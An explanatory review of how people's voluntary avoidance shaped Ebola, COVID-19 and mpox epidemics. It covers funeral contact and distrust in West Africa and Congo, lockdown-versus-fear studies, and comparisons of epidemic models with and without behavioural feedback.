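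*Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change* cites a study of people across West Africa who had been exposed to Ebola at funerals and later became cases. Of those who answered, 65 percent said they had touched the body, and this share fell significantly after October 2014. The drop suggests that fewer people were touching the dead, although some may have become less willing to admit it.

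The same paper puts the initial reproduction number at 1.2 to 2.2. Reducing transmission by 17 to 55 percent would then have been enough to stop the growth, so neither avoidance nor treatment had to be very effective.

### When frightened people hide or flee

Avoiding hospitals protected healthy people from SARS, but sick people who stayed away from Ebola treatment centres exposed their families to the virus. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* describes how officials first campaigned to persuade people that Ebola was real. As fear and stigma grew, hiding illness became common, and officials had to start encouraging people to seek help.

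The formula for Lofa shows how much concealment can matter. If RC is 1.5, about the average that Funk and colleagues estimated, at least 54 percent of patients must seek care for the outbreak to shrink. If 60 percent do, Rt is 0.94. If people then become more frightened and cut their contact with the sick by a fifth, but only 20 percent of patients still seek care, Rt rises to 1.05 and the outbreak grows.

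People who flee can carry the infection to places where nobody is yet being careful, and one such journey can start an outbreak. A relative who had brought Lofa's first patient home from Guinea later fell ill and was taken to hospital. She fled to Monrovia, the capital, and then to another county, where she died of confirmed Ebola.

*Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response* reports interviews in which Liberians explained why some people avoided Ebola treatment units: they feared that the food, water or chlorine there would kill them. About two thirds of Ebola patients in Lofa died, so families could easily believe that people who entered a unit would not return. A Lofa resident said that survivors had changed people's minds. The new treatment centre in Lofa let relatives see patients from a safe distance, and Funk and colleagues found no reports of resistance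 to response teams after July.

### Distrust in eastern Congo

During the outbreak of 2018–20 in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, attackers killed more than 25 health workers. Vinck and colleagues surveyed residents in September 2018. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* sets their results beside those of its own survey in North Kivu province:

| | Vinck and colleagues | North Kivu survey |
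|---|---|---|
| Trust health workers | 61.5 percent | 83 percent |
| Would accept an Ebola vaccine | 63.3 percent | 85 percent |

A World Health Organization survey found that only about a third of respondents trusted Ebola responders, according to allAfrica's *Ebola in Congo Is Also a Crisis of Trust* (2026). People may trust a local nurse but distrust an outside team that arrives with police, so the answer depends on whom the question is about and on where and when it is asked.

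*On the coloniality of global public health* objects to the conclusion drawn from the survey by Vinck and colleagues, that people refused care and vaccines because they did not believe Ebola was real. The paper argues that this blames people with Ebola for its spread. The conclusion also has a statistical problem, because a single survey can show that people who distrust responders are less willing to cooperate, but their distrust may come from bad experiences with armed groups, officials or earlier medical campaigns.

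Events in 2026 suggest that disbelief is only part of the problem, since people who do not recognise the disease may not know to avoid it. In May, Congo confirmed an outbreak in Ituri province of Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The deaths had begun in late April, when a nurse fell ill and died. Mourners touched his body and later his wife's, and 15 members of one family died within two weeks. The symptoms were plain to see, but many people blamed supernatural forces, as Truthdig's *In Congo, a Newly Complex Ebola Emergency* (2026) describes.

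Some residents became careful once they saw others die. *Inside the epicenter of the Ebola outbreak in DRC* (Kent and Mwisi, 2026) quotes a man in the city of Bunia who had thought the disease was a joke until then and who set up a washbasin at home. A cocoa seller always wore a mask but could not afford to turn away customers who didn't.

Others resisted the response. In late May attackers burned isolation tents at a hospital in Mongbwalu, and 18 patients fled (Geo News, *Ebola patients flee in attacks on Congo health facilities, hobbling response*, 2026). Of the four whose test results had come back, one had Ebola. Seven more patients escaped during attacks the next day. The hospital's medical director said the attackers wanted to take and bury the bodies of people who had died of Ebola.

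In *How mistrust emerged in real time in the Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, Park, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that communities in Ituri accepted that Ebola was real but saw the response as a business. The researchers trace this view to memories of corruption, violence and unequal benefits in earlier epidemics. If they are right, a campaign to convince people that the virus exists may make them more afraid without making them more willing to report a sick relative.

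The outbreak was still going on in November. Doran (2026), in *Why Is the DRC Ebola Outbreak Continuing?*, cites violence, unpaid wages and community resistance as obstacles to care and contact tracing. Avoidance may still have had an effect. War, late detection and the lack of a vaccine also hampered the response, and reports of attacks and escapes do not show how many other people kept away from the sick.

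### What makes an infection easier to avoid

SARS and Ebola spread mainly after symptoms appear, so people have some idea whom to avoid. Suppose everyone withdraws from contact as soon as they fall ill. If θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, or without any, then

Rt = R0 × θ

For SARS in Hong Kong, where R0 was estimated at 2.7, R0 × θ is below 1 if θ is less than 37 percent. For Ebola, with an upper estimate of 2.2, θ must be below 45 percent. *Epidemiology, transmission dynamics and control of SARS* (2004) attributes the success of isolation and quarantine partly to patients being most infectious after their symptoms began. People with HIV, by contrast, can infect others for years while they look and feel well.

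A deadlier disease also gives people a stronger warning for the same number of infections. In the plateau described by Weitz and colleagues, 10,000 infections a day led to 100 deaths a day. Ebola killed two thirds of patients in Lofa, and at that rate only about 150 infections a day would cause as many deaths. Ebola deaths also follow soon after the first symptoms, so the warning comes sooner.

The contacts that spread Ebola are among the hardest to give up. In late May 2014, a 65-year-old woman died at her family's home in Lofa, where others washed and dressed her body before taking it to Sierra Leone for burial. Nine of her relatives in Lofa and seven people who had attended the burial later died of confirmed Ebola. They probably had little idea of the danger, but even a frightened family will find it hard to leave a mother's body unwashed or a sick child alone. A trusted treatment centre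 or burial team can take over these tasks, which avoidance alone cannot do.

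## COVID-19: movement, spending and the effect of mandates

In March 2020, people in many countries began staying home in the same weeks that their governments told them to. Comparing one country before and after its lockdown therefore overstates the effect of the order, because it includes the drop in activity that fear would have caused anyway. To separate the two effects, economists compared places with similar epidemics but different rules, using phone and bank records to track behaviour day by day.

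### Both sides of a state line

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used phone-location data to count weekly visits to 2.25 million American businesses, mostly shops, restaurants and personal services, from 1 March to 16 May 2020. Visits had fallen 60 percent by the week of 12 April.

Shelter-in-place orders seem to have caused only a small part of this. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that an order reduced visits to a business by about 7 percent. They compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, that were under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf across the border in Iowa did not. People on both sides presumably heard much the same news and were about equally afraid. A simpler comparison gives a much larger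 effect: visits to a business were about 51 percent lower in weeks when its county had an order than in weeks when it did not. That figure overstates the effect of the orders because counties issued them when the epidemic was getting worse, which would have kept people at home anyway.

Goolsbee and Syverson describe this as 7 of the 60 percentage points. That overstates the effect of the orders, because 7 percent of the visits that remained after people had already cut back is about 3 percent of the normal number.

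Limiting the comparison to places whose neighbours never had an order, or to places where the order came at different times, hardly changed the estimate. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 percent. People didn't rush to the shops in the week before an order, and customers didn't travel further once it was in force, as they would have if many had crossed the border to find open businesses.

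Several patterns suggest that people stayed away because they feared infection. Visits began to fall before most orders, and fell further where more local people had died. The busiest fifth of businesses in each industry and state lost over 70 percent of their visits, while the quietest fifth lost about 45 percent. There was no such difference in the same weeks of 2019.

Local deaths may explain less of the fall in visits than Goolsbee and Syverson suggest. Within a commuting zone, a doubling of a county's death toll was associated with about 2 percent fewer visits, an elasticity of 0.03. They calculate that the rise in deaths would therefore account for a 30 percent fall in visits, half of the total fall. But they seem to apply the national death toll to every county. A county with 100 deaths would have lost about 15 percent of its visits. Many counties had no deaths for much of the period,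 so a lot of the fear must have come from news about other places. During SARS, patients in Taiwan likewise responded more to the national case count than to cases in their own township.

### Denmark and Sweden

Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison between Denmark and Sweden, where the epidemic took off in the same week of February. On 11 March the Danish government announced that it would close schools, universities and the borders, and a week later it closed shopping malls and hairdressers and limited restaurants to takeaway. Sweden banned large events and allowed bars and restaurants to serve only seated customers, but otherwise relied mostly on advice.

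The data came from about 860,000 customers of Danske Bank, up to 5 April. The working paper, Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, compares spending with the same days a year earlier:

| | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Danish shutdown | 2.9 percent higher | 1.3 percent higher |
| After the Danish shutdown | 25.9 percent lower | 23.5 percent lower |
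| Fall | 28.7 points | 24.8 points |

The difference of 3.9 percentage points is the estimated effect of the shutdown, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 5 points. By this estimate, the shutdown caused about a seventh of the fall in Danish spending.

The effect varied with age. Danes under 30 cut their spending by about 10 percentage points more than Swedes of the same age, while Danes aged 70 and over cut theirs by about 5 points less. Andersen and colleagues conclude that the shutdown restrained young people, who had less to fear from the virus, and so made it safer for old people to go out. But on 16 March the Swedish government advised people over 70 to limit close contact with others, which could also explain why older Swedes cut their spending more than older Danes.

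Sweden had some restrictions of its own, so its 25 percent fall in spending does not measure voluntary avoidance alone. Part of the fall may also have come from people spending less because they feared for their jobs. This should not distort the difference between the two countries, because stock markets and unemployment claims moved in much the same way in both.

### What the comparisons miss

Some economists credit official measures with much larger effects. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60 percent of the fall in American employment to state social distancing policies. Goolsbee and Syverson object that employment may have started to fall before the policies took effect. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* reviews work by Rojas and colleagues, who found no significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed schools and states that had not.

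A more basic difficulty is that people may react to the news of an order as well as to the order itself. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is severe, whether or not anyone enforces it. The news also reaches people across the border. Suppose the Illinois order cut visits by 20 percent in Moline and alarmed people in Davenport enough to cut visits there by 14 percent. The border comparison would find an effect of only 7 percent (0.80/0.86 is about 0.93). Swedes could also see that Denmark and most of Europe were closing. If many people reacted to such news, both natural experiments underestimate the orders' effect.

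An order that prevents infections in Illinois protects Iowans who work or shop there, so comparing the two sides of the border would also understate the order's benefit to health.

Orders can also change where people go without greatly changing how often they go out. Goolsbee and Syverson found that restrictions on restaurants and bars reduced visits to them by almost 30 percent and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27 percent. An evening in a crowded bar is probably much more likely to infect someone than ten minutes in a supermarket, but each counts as one visit in the phone data. The restrictions may therefore have reduced infections by more than they reduced visits.

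People may not have been careful enough, even if the orders did little to change their behaviour. In an article from the Chicago Booth business school, Syverson says that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals the benefit to themselves, without fully counting the harm of infecting others. He therefore sees a sound economic case for restricting contact more than people would on their own.

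### A small difference in spending, a large one in deaths

When the working paper appeared in May 2020, deaths from all causes were about 40 percent above normal in Sweden and about 2 percent above normal in Denmark. By 23 July, Sweden had 561 COVID-19 deaths per million people, while Norway and Finland had between 47 and 59, according to *Trading Health for Wealth*.

A modest difference in behaviour could have produced a gap like this. If each infected Dane passed the virus to 20 percent fewer people than each infected Swede, and one infection led to the next after about five days, then daily infections in Denmark would be about a sixth of those in Sweden after 40 days. Spending in the two countries could differ by only a few percentage points over the same period.

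But orders may not have caused the whole gap. Mortality in the two countries diverged about two weeks after the Danish shutdown, and people who died of COVID-19 had typically caught it at least three weeks earlier, so some of the difference may have arisen before the shutdown. Sweden's rules were also about as strict as Finland's on average (39 and 38 on the index used in *Trading Health for Wealth*), though Finland had acted faster, which matters a great deal when infections are doubling every few days. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle*, which compares Danish and Swedish policy up to October 2020, says it is difficult to tell how much of the difference came from Denmark's use of laws rather than recommendations.

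In *Voluntary or mandatory restrictions?*, Andersson used 2020 data from across Europe and found that further restrictions reduced excess deaths only a little, while their economic cost rose quickly. People also kept their distance more where infections were common. Such comparisons can understate the benefit of restrictions, because governments tend to impose the strictest rules where the epidemic is worst.

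If most of the economic loss came from fear, Sweden should have gained little by staying open. In its first year of data, *Coronavirus pandemic in the Nordic countries* found that Sweden's economy recovered at about the same pace as its neighbours', and that a disproportionate number of Swedes died.

### Counting contacts

Epidemic models need the number of contacts that could pass on the virus. Shop visits are a poor substitute for that number, which contact surveys measure more directly. *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19* (Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020) reports the first round of one such survey, CoMix, carried out in the United Kingdom from 24 to 27 March 2020. The researchers asked 1,356 adults to list everyone they had touched or exchanged at least a few words with in person the day before.

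People reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, compared with 10.8 in the 2005–06 POLYMOD survey. The share of contacts that took place at home rose from about a third to 58 percent. Contacts outside the home therefore fell from about seven a day to just over one.

To see what this meant for the epidemic, Jarvis and colleagues arranged the contacts in a table by the ages of the two people. From such a table one can calculate how fast an infection would multiply as it passes between age groups. On this measure, spread fell to 24 percent of its earlier level. Starting from an R0 of 2.6, that gives

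Rt = 2.6 × 0.24 = 0.62

with a 95 percent interval of 0.37 to 0.89. The estimate assumes that each contact was as likely to transmit the virus as before. The survey also left out children, so Jarvis and colleagues filled in their contacts from the older survey, without those at school. Halving the contacts of 5- to 17-year-olds in the older data, in case teenagers now met fewer people, raised the estimate only to 0.69.

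Unfortunately for the question of mandates, the survey began the day after the government announced its lockdown. Contacts had been falling for several days before that, but CoMix did not record by how much. It did ask people about outings they had planned for the previous week, when the government had closed pubs, restaurants and cinemas:

| Planned outing | People | Went | Closed or cancelled | Chose not to go |
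|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub | 366 | 29 percent | 33 percent | 7 percent |
| Restaurant | 271 | 10 percent | 44 percent | 37 percent |
| Cinema | 133 | 8 percent | 41 percent | 32 percent |
| Supermarket | 1,127 | 86 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Closures stopped more of these outings than choice did, especially trips to pubs, where people spend hours close together. The figures understate voluntary avoidance because they leave out anyone who was already too worried to make plans. Some of those who found the cinema closed might also have changed their minds about going. Still, the figures suggest that the balance between fear and orders varied by type of contact, which an average over all businesses would hide.

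### Who could stay away

Of the employed people in households that CoMix surveyed in March 2020, 54 percent had not gone to their workplace in the previous week. The rest included people who could not work from home. *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gimma, Munday and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoMix later had to let participants report contacts in groups, because those who worked with patients or the public met too many people to list one by one. A few participants with very many contacts, often at work, noticeably raised the average.

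Such jobs have a disproportionate effect on the epidemic. Suppose nine people in ten have two contacts a day and the tenth has twenty. The average is 3.8, but the tenth person accounts for more than half of all contacts. That person is more likely than the others to catch the virus and has more people to pass it on to. If everyone else became even more careful, much of the transmission would remain.

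People cannot easily avoid those they live with. In the first CoMix survey, people who lived alone reported 1.6 contacts a day, while those in households of more than four reported 4.7.

Staying at home also costs wages. Phone records show that in the first month after governments imposed restrictions, visits to shops and places of leisure fell by 16 percentage points less in low-income countries than in high-income ones. Denmark's government covered 75 percent of the salaries of private-sector employees whose firms sent them home, and Sweden's guaranteed workers up to 90 percent of their pay when employers cut their hours. The voluntary fall in Swedish spending is therefore weak evidence of what people would do without such support.

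*Improving policy design and epidemic response using integrated models of economic choice* simulates the early months of the pandemic, when going to work in person was a major source of risk. It compares banning in-person work, paying people not to do it and letting them choose. People in the model differ in how badly the disease would harm them and how much they need the income. For example, a poor worker with a weak heart may have the most to fear from infection but still go to work. The choice of policy can widen or narrow the gap between people with different risks and financial needs.

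### Which precautions lasted

Imperial College London and the polling company YouGov surveyed people in 14 countries about their precautions from April to November 2020, and collected about 239,000 responses. After adjusting for changes in how strict the rules were, the average score for avoiding gatherings fell by 0.68 points on a five-point scale between the first and sixth months of restrictions, then recovered slightly. Mask wearing rose steadily, and by the eighth month its score was almost a point higher than in the first.

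Phone records from 124 countries show a similar decline in staying at home. After the same adjustment for the rules, people had given up nearly half of their initial change in behaviour by the sixth month. Part of this was a response to lower risk. Adjusting for the trend in deaths, internet searches about COVID-19 and temperature removes about a fifth of the decline. The rest is consistent with fatigue, but also with other explanations, such as weaker police enforcement or people learning to go out more safely.

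The last possibility resembles the version of fatigue in the model by Weitz and colleagues in which people replace staying at home with a less tiring precaution. Mask use rose as distancing declined, which fits that version, but the surveys cannot show whether masks prevented as many infections as the extra contact caused.

Running out of money does not seem to explain most of the decline in caution. Visits to shops and places of leisure recovered by 21 percentage points in high-income countries and by 15 in low-income ones, although people in high-income countries had also cut back more at first. Caution declined in much the same way among unemployed people as among people with jobs. The surveys did not record individuals' incomes, so this evidence is not conclusive. Trust in other people made a clearer difference. Caution declined less in countries where people tend to trust strangers,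 perhaps because they expected others to keep their distance too. Trust in government institutions had no such effect.

Hong Kong provides a stronger case for fatigue, because cases and deaths there rose between March and December 2020. *Population Adherence to Infection Control Behaviors* surveyed 765 people in March and 651 in December. In December, people were still wearing masks and washing their hands, but they kept their distance much less than in March.

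The contrast between masks and distance was common but not universal. *Adherence to infection prevention measures and vaccine uptake among pregnant women* found that more pregnant women and new mothers in Sweden wore masks as the pandemic went on, although the authorities did not officially recommend masks. But *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites surveys in five cities in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in which mask wearing declined. Some people also avoided shops for a long time. In Somerville, Massachusetts, trips to clusters of shops and other amenities were still about 70 percent below their 2019 level in November and December 2020, according to *The impact of COVID-19 on trips to urban amenities*.

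None of these studies measured tiredness itself, but *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* did. It surveyed 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany and found that people more weary of the recommendations also reported following them less. People who dislike a rule may both break it and say they are tired of it, so the study added an experiment with 1,584 people that varied how demotivated they felt. Greater demotivation lowered their intention to follow the recommendations, though it is less certain whether it would have changed their behaviour.

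A scoping review by Harris, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), *Emerging frontiers in infectious disease modelling*, still lists fatigue, unequal access and the gap between recorded and perceived risk among the main problems for models that combine disease and behaviour. The pandemic produced a lot of data on movement, but much less on why people moved.

### Was voluntary avoidance enough?

People changed their behaviour a great deal without being ordered to. In the spring of 2020, stay-at-home orders accounted for perhaps a tenth of the fall in American shop visits, and Denmark's shutdown accounted for about a seventh of the fall in spending there. Even if these measures had three times as much effect because they also alarmed people elsewhere, they would account for less than half of each fall.

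It is harder to say whether this was enough to bring Rt below 1. With an R0 of 2.6 and almost everyone susceptible, transmission has to fall to less than 38 percent of normal. American shop visits fell to about 40 percent of normal. If transmission fell in proportion to visits, Rt would be 1.04, and a further cut of 7 percent would turn slow growth into slow decline. If it fell in proportion to the square of visits, as in Dasaratha's model, Rt would be 0.42. Neither calculation includes transmission in homes and workplaces. The R0 of 2.6 is also uncertain, because *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* argues that models without behaviour underestimate how transmissible an infection is.

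Sweden came closest to a test of voluntary avoidance. In early May 2020 the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care there fell below 500 for the first time in a month, so transmission had probably slowed to an Rt of about 1 or less some weeks earlier. Immunity can't have contributed much to the slowdown. If the virus killed 1 percent of those it infected, the 561 deaths per million by late July imply that fewer than 6 percent of Swedes had caught it. Voluntary avoidance probably caused most of the slowdown, but Sweden had also banned large events and advised universities and senior high schools to teach remotely. If Rt stays near 1 while many people are infected, many more people die than if it falls quickly to 0.6.

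In England, caution lasted after the first lockdown but was probably too weak to prevent another wave. Gimma and colleagues found that people had fewer contacts during lockdowns than between them, and that even at their highest, contacts reached only about half the pre-pandemic level. With an R0 of 2.6, halving contacts gives an Rt of 1.3 if nothing else has changed, and infections then double about every two weeks. Masks and meeting outdoors would have lowered Rt somewhat, and reopening schools in September would have raised it. England entered its second lockdown on 5 November 2020.

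## Do models with behaviour fit and forecast better?

Phone records and surveys show that people cut their contacts in 2020. If this slowed the epidemic, a model that includes this reaction should fit the recorded deaths better than one in which people carry on as normal, and forecast better too. Researchers have mostly checked this against COVID-19 deaths, because case counts depend heavily on how many people get tested.

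### The shape of the first wave

Weitz and colleagues compared their plateau model with data from the 17 US states where smoothed daily deaths had peaked above ten by 7 June 2020. For each state, they counted the days it took deaths to rise from a tenth of their maximum to the peak, then looked at deaths the same number of days after the peak. In a symmetrical epidemic, deaths would have fallen back to a tenth of the maximum by then. Deaths generally fell much more slowly than they had risen, as the model predicts. Minnesota and North Carolina came closest to a plateau, while Indiana and Maryland came closest to a simple peak.

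A slow decline can have other causes. A state's figures are the sum of many local outbreaks, and if these start at different times, the total falls slowly even if each outbreak has a sharp peak. The time from infection to death also varies, which prolongs the decline in deaths.

Movement data gave a stricter test. If people react to current deaths, they should go out least when deaths are highest. Washington and New York came close to this pattern. In Washington, movement stayed low as deaths fell, while in New York it dropped as deaths rose and recovered as they fell, with little delay. In most of the other states, movement recovered too early to fit the pattern. Weitz and colleagues added fatigue to the model to explain this early recovery, so the same data can't also test the fatigue explanation. People may also have been following case counts, which usually peak before deaths do.

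### One extra parameter

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (September 2026), Pant and colleagues compared models with and without the feedback by fitting both to daily deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. They tried three formulas for how deaths reduce contact, including the one from Weitz and colleagues with k = 1. Each formula has one parameter, which measures how strongly people react. Setting it to zero, so that behaviour never changes, gives the model without the feedback.

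With each formula, the model with behaviour fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. For the best-performing formula, Pant and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. The data were more than 20 times as probable under the model with behaviour in 12 places, and between 3 and 20 times as probable in another six. An extra parameter usually improves the fit even if it doesn't describe anything real, but Bayes factors partly correct for this.

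The December 2025 version of *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* covered 30 locations and found that the model with behaviour fit better in at least 28. The published version leaves out places where deaths in the last two weeks still averaged more than 40 percent of their peak. The behavioural feedback predicts long plateaus, so excluding these places probably makes the model with behaviour look less successful than it would in a full sample.

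In New York, the Bayes factor favoured the model without behaviour by about 50 to 1, even though New York had one of the worst early outbreaks, strict public health measures and well-documented changes in behaviour. Deaths there rose and fell fairly symmetrically, possibly because contact fell quickly and stayed low. A model in which people never react and immunity stops the epidemic can produce the same curve.

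### Errors in R0 and final size

The model without behaviour gave a lower R0 in all 20 places, with a median gap of 1.26. It has only one transmission rate to account for both the rapid growth in March and the slow decline in May, so the fitted rate falls in between. A model with behaviour can start with a higher rate and let people's reactions bring it down. When Pant and colleagues simulated epidemics with a known R0, the model without behaviour also underestimated it, and the error grew with the strength of the reaction. *Effects of adaptive protective behavior on the dynamics of sexually transmitted infections* (2015) had found the same error in a simulation, where a model with fixed contacts estimated an R0 of 1.03 instead of the true 1.2.

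The model without behaviour had a lower R0 but gave a larger final size in every place, by a median of 3 percentage points and by almost 8 in Wisconsin. Pant and colleagues prove that, for the same R0, a reaction that only reduces transmission can't increase the final size.

But the final sizes look far too high in both models. In all three formulas people react only to current deaths, so at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population eventually catches the infection. The fits kept R0 at or above 1.2, and the median gap in R0 between the two models was 1.26. In half of the places, the model with behaviour therefore has an R0 of at least 2.46 and a final size of at least 59 percent. If the virus killed 1 percent of those infected, only about 6 percent of Americans had caught it by the time the United States had recorded 200,000 deaths.

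The 59 percent is the share of people who would eventually be infected if nothing else changed, not the share infected by July. Still, once deaths have levelled off in these models, they fall only as people become immune, so a large share of the population must already have been infected for deaths to drop as they did. The models could fit the deaths with that many infections because the fitting allowed a fatality rate as low as about one in 100,000. The model with behaviour probably reproduced the decline in deaths partly by overestimating how many people were immune.

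Ignoring behaviour can also make an epidemic look too small. In the simulations of *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections* (2025), models without behaviour estimated R0 at about 1 and predicted fewer than ten infections on average when fitted to a brief rise in cases followed by a longer decline. Such models underestimate R0 more consistently than they overestimate the size of an epidemic.

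### Three ways to represent behaviour

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, asked which representation of behaviour works best. They fitted three models to weekly deaths in the first wave in eight cities and the South African province of Gauteng:

- The movement model takes its changes in contact from Google's phone-location data. If movement falls to 70 percent of normal, contact falls to 0.7 squared, or 49 percent.
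- The cautious-group model moves susceptible people into a group with a lower risk as reported deaths rise, and lets them drift back later.
- The death-formula model divides transmission by a number that grows with recent and total deaths, much like the version by Weitz and colleagues with memory.

The table gives each model's average error as a percentage of average weekly deaths. The last column shows which model did best after a penalty for the number of estimated parameters.

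| Place | Movement | Cautious group | Death formula | Best after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 41 | 18 | 35 | Cautious group |
| Chicago | 20 | 14 | 20 | Cautious group |
| Gauteng | 32 | 25 | 34 | Movement |
| Jakarta | 14 | 13 | 14 | Movement |
| London | 12 | 7 | 18 | Cautious group |
| Madrid | 28 | 10 | 24 | Cautious group |
| New York | 13 | 13 | 21 | Movement |
| Rio de Janeiro | 23 | 33 | 52 | Movement |
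| Santiago | 24 | 25 | 32 | Movement |

The cautious-group model had the smallest error in seven places (before rounding, it was slightly ahead in New York), but the penalised comparison favoured the movement model in five. The movement model takes the movement data as given instead of estimating them, so the penalty does not count the large amount of information about behaviour that they provide. A comparison using Bayes factors favoured the cautious-group model in most places. The other two models reproduced the height and timing of the peak better.

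Models that fit the deaths about equally well can give different estimates of how contagious the virus was. In London the three estimates of R0 ranged from 2.38 to 2.77. In Santiago the movement model gave 4.20, the cautious-group model 1.87 and the death-formula model 1.77. The Santiago estimates imply herd immunity thresholds ranging from 44 to 76 percent.

A fall in movement of about a third would be enough to explain the gap between the R0 estimates for Santiago. The movement model would then cut contact to 44 percent of normal, so it would need an R0 of 4.2 to produce the same growth as an R0 of 1.87 with normal contact. If staying at home reduced risky contacts by less than the model assumes, 4.2 is too high. In Bogotá and Gauteng, the movement model put Rt below 1 in March or April 2020, when people had begun staying at home, but cases and deaths went on to rise.

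None of the three models separates voluntary avoidance from obedience to rules. Gozzi and colleagues also did not include a model with fixed behaviour, so their results can guide how to represent behaviour but don't show how much including it improves fit or forecasts.

### Forecasting four weeks ahead

Gozzi and colleagues also refitted each model every week, using only deaths up to that point, and forecast the next four weeks. They scored the forecasts on both accuracy and stated uncertainty, and compared them with a simple rule that deaths will stay at their latest level. A score below 1 beats the rule:

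| Model | Median score | Forecasts that beat the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70 percent |
| Movement | 0.67 | 60 percent |
| Death formula | 0.83 | 58 percent |

The movement model had the best median score in six of the nine places, but its lead over the cautious-group model was statistically significant in only three of those six. The cautious-group model was significantly better in the remaining three places, including Bogotá, where the movement model did worse than the simple rule. Forecasting with the movement model requires assuming that people will keep moving around as they did in the latest data. The other two models can predict that people will become more careful as deaths rise.

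Averaging the three models usually gave better forecasts than any one of them. All three also beat two methods that just fit growth curves to past deaths. However, Gozzi and colleagues used corrected death counts that forecasters in 2020 did not have.

### Forecasting months ahead

Over longer periods, behaviour has more time to change. A model of Santa Clara County in California, described in *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*, estimated the effective reproduction number at 0.64 in late May 2020. It predicted the epidemic well through June, then missed the rise in cases that followed the relaxation of stay-at-home orders. Other models assumed continued growth and overestimated spread. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* notes that many transmission models predicted far too much spread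 even within four weeks, probably because people and governments reacted.

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined 490,210 forecasts of US deaths that 61 models submitted to a public collection between April 2020 and March 2021. Models that only fitted curves or patterns to past data did well at short range, but models that represented transmission were more accurate beyond four or five weeks. A forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to behavioural feedback, which pulls Rt back towards 1 and so keeps deaths from changing much.

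Rahmandad and colleagues then built their own small model to see which features mattered. In it, transmission falls as people perceive a higher risk of death. Perceived risk follows the death rate with a delay, which can be longer when deaths are falling, because people may take up precautions faster than they drop them. The researchers refitted the model for each of 46 dates, using only data from before that date, and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead in 53 states and territories.

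This model beat the median forecast of the collection. Without the feedback, it did much worse than the median and worse than most individual models. This is the best evidence that behaviour improves forecasts, because it compares the same model with and without the feedback on deaths not used to fit it. Another feature, resetting the number of infected people to match the latest deaths before each forecast, helped only for about eight weeks.

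The model by Rahmandad and colleagues also ranked second among individual models for forecasts beyond five weeks. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation was one of the best long-range forecasters. Its first forecasts had assumed deaths would fall as fast as they rose, but by then its model assumed governments would impose restrictions whenever daily deaths passed eight per million, which is also a form of feedback.

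The test has limits. Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the period it forecasts, and knowing what had happened may have influenced their choices. Epidemics in different states also rose and fell together, so a model that gets the autumn 2020 peak right scores well in dozens of states at once. The forecasts end before the Delta variant spread and before vaccination had much effect on deaths. The feedback in the model also includes government measures, so its success is not evidence for voluntary avoidance alone.

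A new epidemic would be harder to forecast. *Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling* (2025) finds that estimates from early pandemic data are often biased and that reliable ones need data from at least one full wave. Forecasters therefore lack reliable estimates of how people will react during the first wave, when they most need them.

### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Researchers can use deaths and cases to estimate Rt, which is the product R0 × S × c, but not to separate the susceptible share (S) from contact relative to normal (c). Suppose R0 is 3 and the decline in cases implies an Rt of about 0.9. Perhaps 70 percent of people are immune and contact is normal (S = 0.3, c = 1), or perhaps 5 percent are immune and contact has fallen to 32 percent of normal (S = 0.95, c = 0.32). Cases fall at about the same speed in both cases, but a return to normal contact would start a large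 epidemic only in the second.

If R0 is unknown too, as it usually is, even more combinations fit. Gozzi and colleagues warn that, in a model with feedback, reporting errors or a more contagious variant can look like a change in behaviour.

*Bayesian Modeling of Dynamic Behavioral Change During an Epidemic* (2022) fitted three models to an outbreak of 316 cases. All three estimated an initial reproduction number of about 2. The model in which people react to the number of cases predicted 235 cases on average. The model in which an official intervention reduces transmission predicted 116, and the one in which transmission can change for any reason predicted 471. The behavioural model came closest, but its prediction was still about a quarter too low, and the comparison does not rule out that caution and official action both reduced transmission.

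### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, spread to more than 110 countries in 2022, mainly through sex between men. In Europe and North America, cases began to fall in July and August, before most men at risk had been vaccinated. Researchers have given three explanations: men had fewer partners, those with the most partners had already become immune through infection, and vaccines protected the rest.

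*Monkeypox Virus* describes a survey of about 17,000 men in 13 countries. Half said they had changed their behaviour, and 93 percent of those said they had cut their number of partners. In the Netherlands, half of 2,460 men surveyed in the summer of 2022 also reported fewer partners. But *Factors potentially contributing to the decline of the mpox outbreak* found almost no change in the records of Dutch sexual health clinics, either in reported behaviour or in the share of tests positive for other infections. The clinics asked about the previous six months, which could hide a change that lasted a few weeks. Men who visit clinics may also differ from men who answer surveys.

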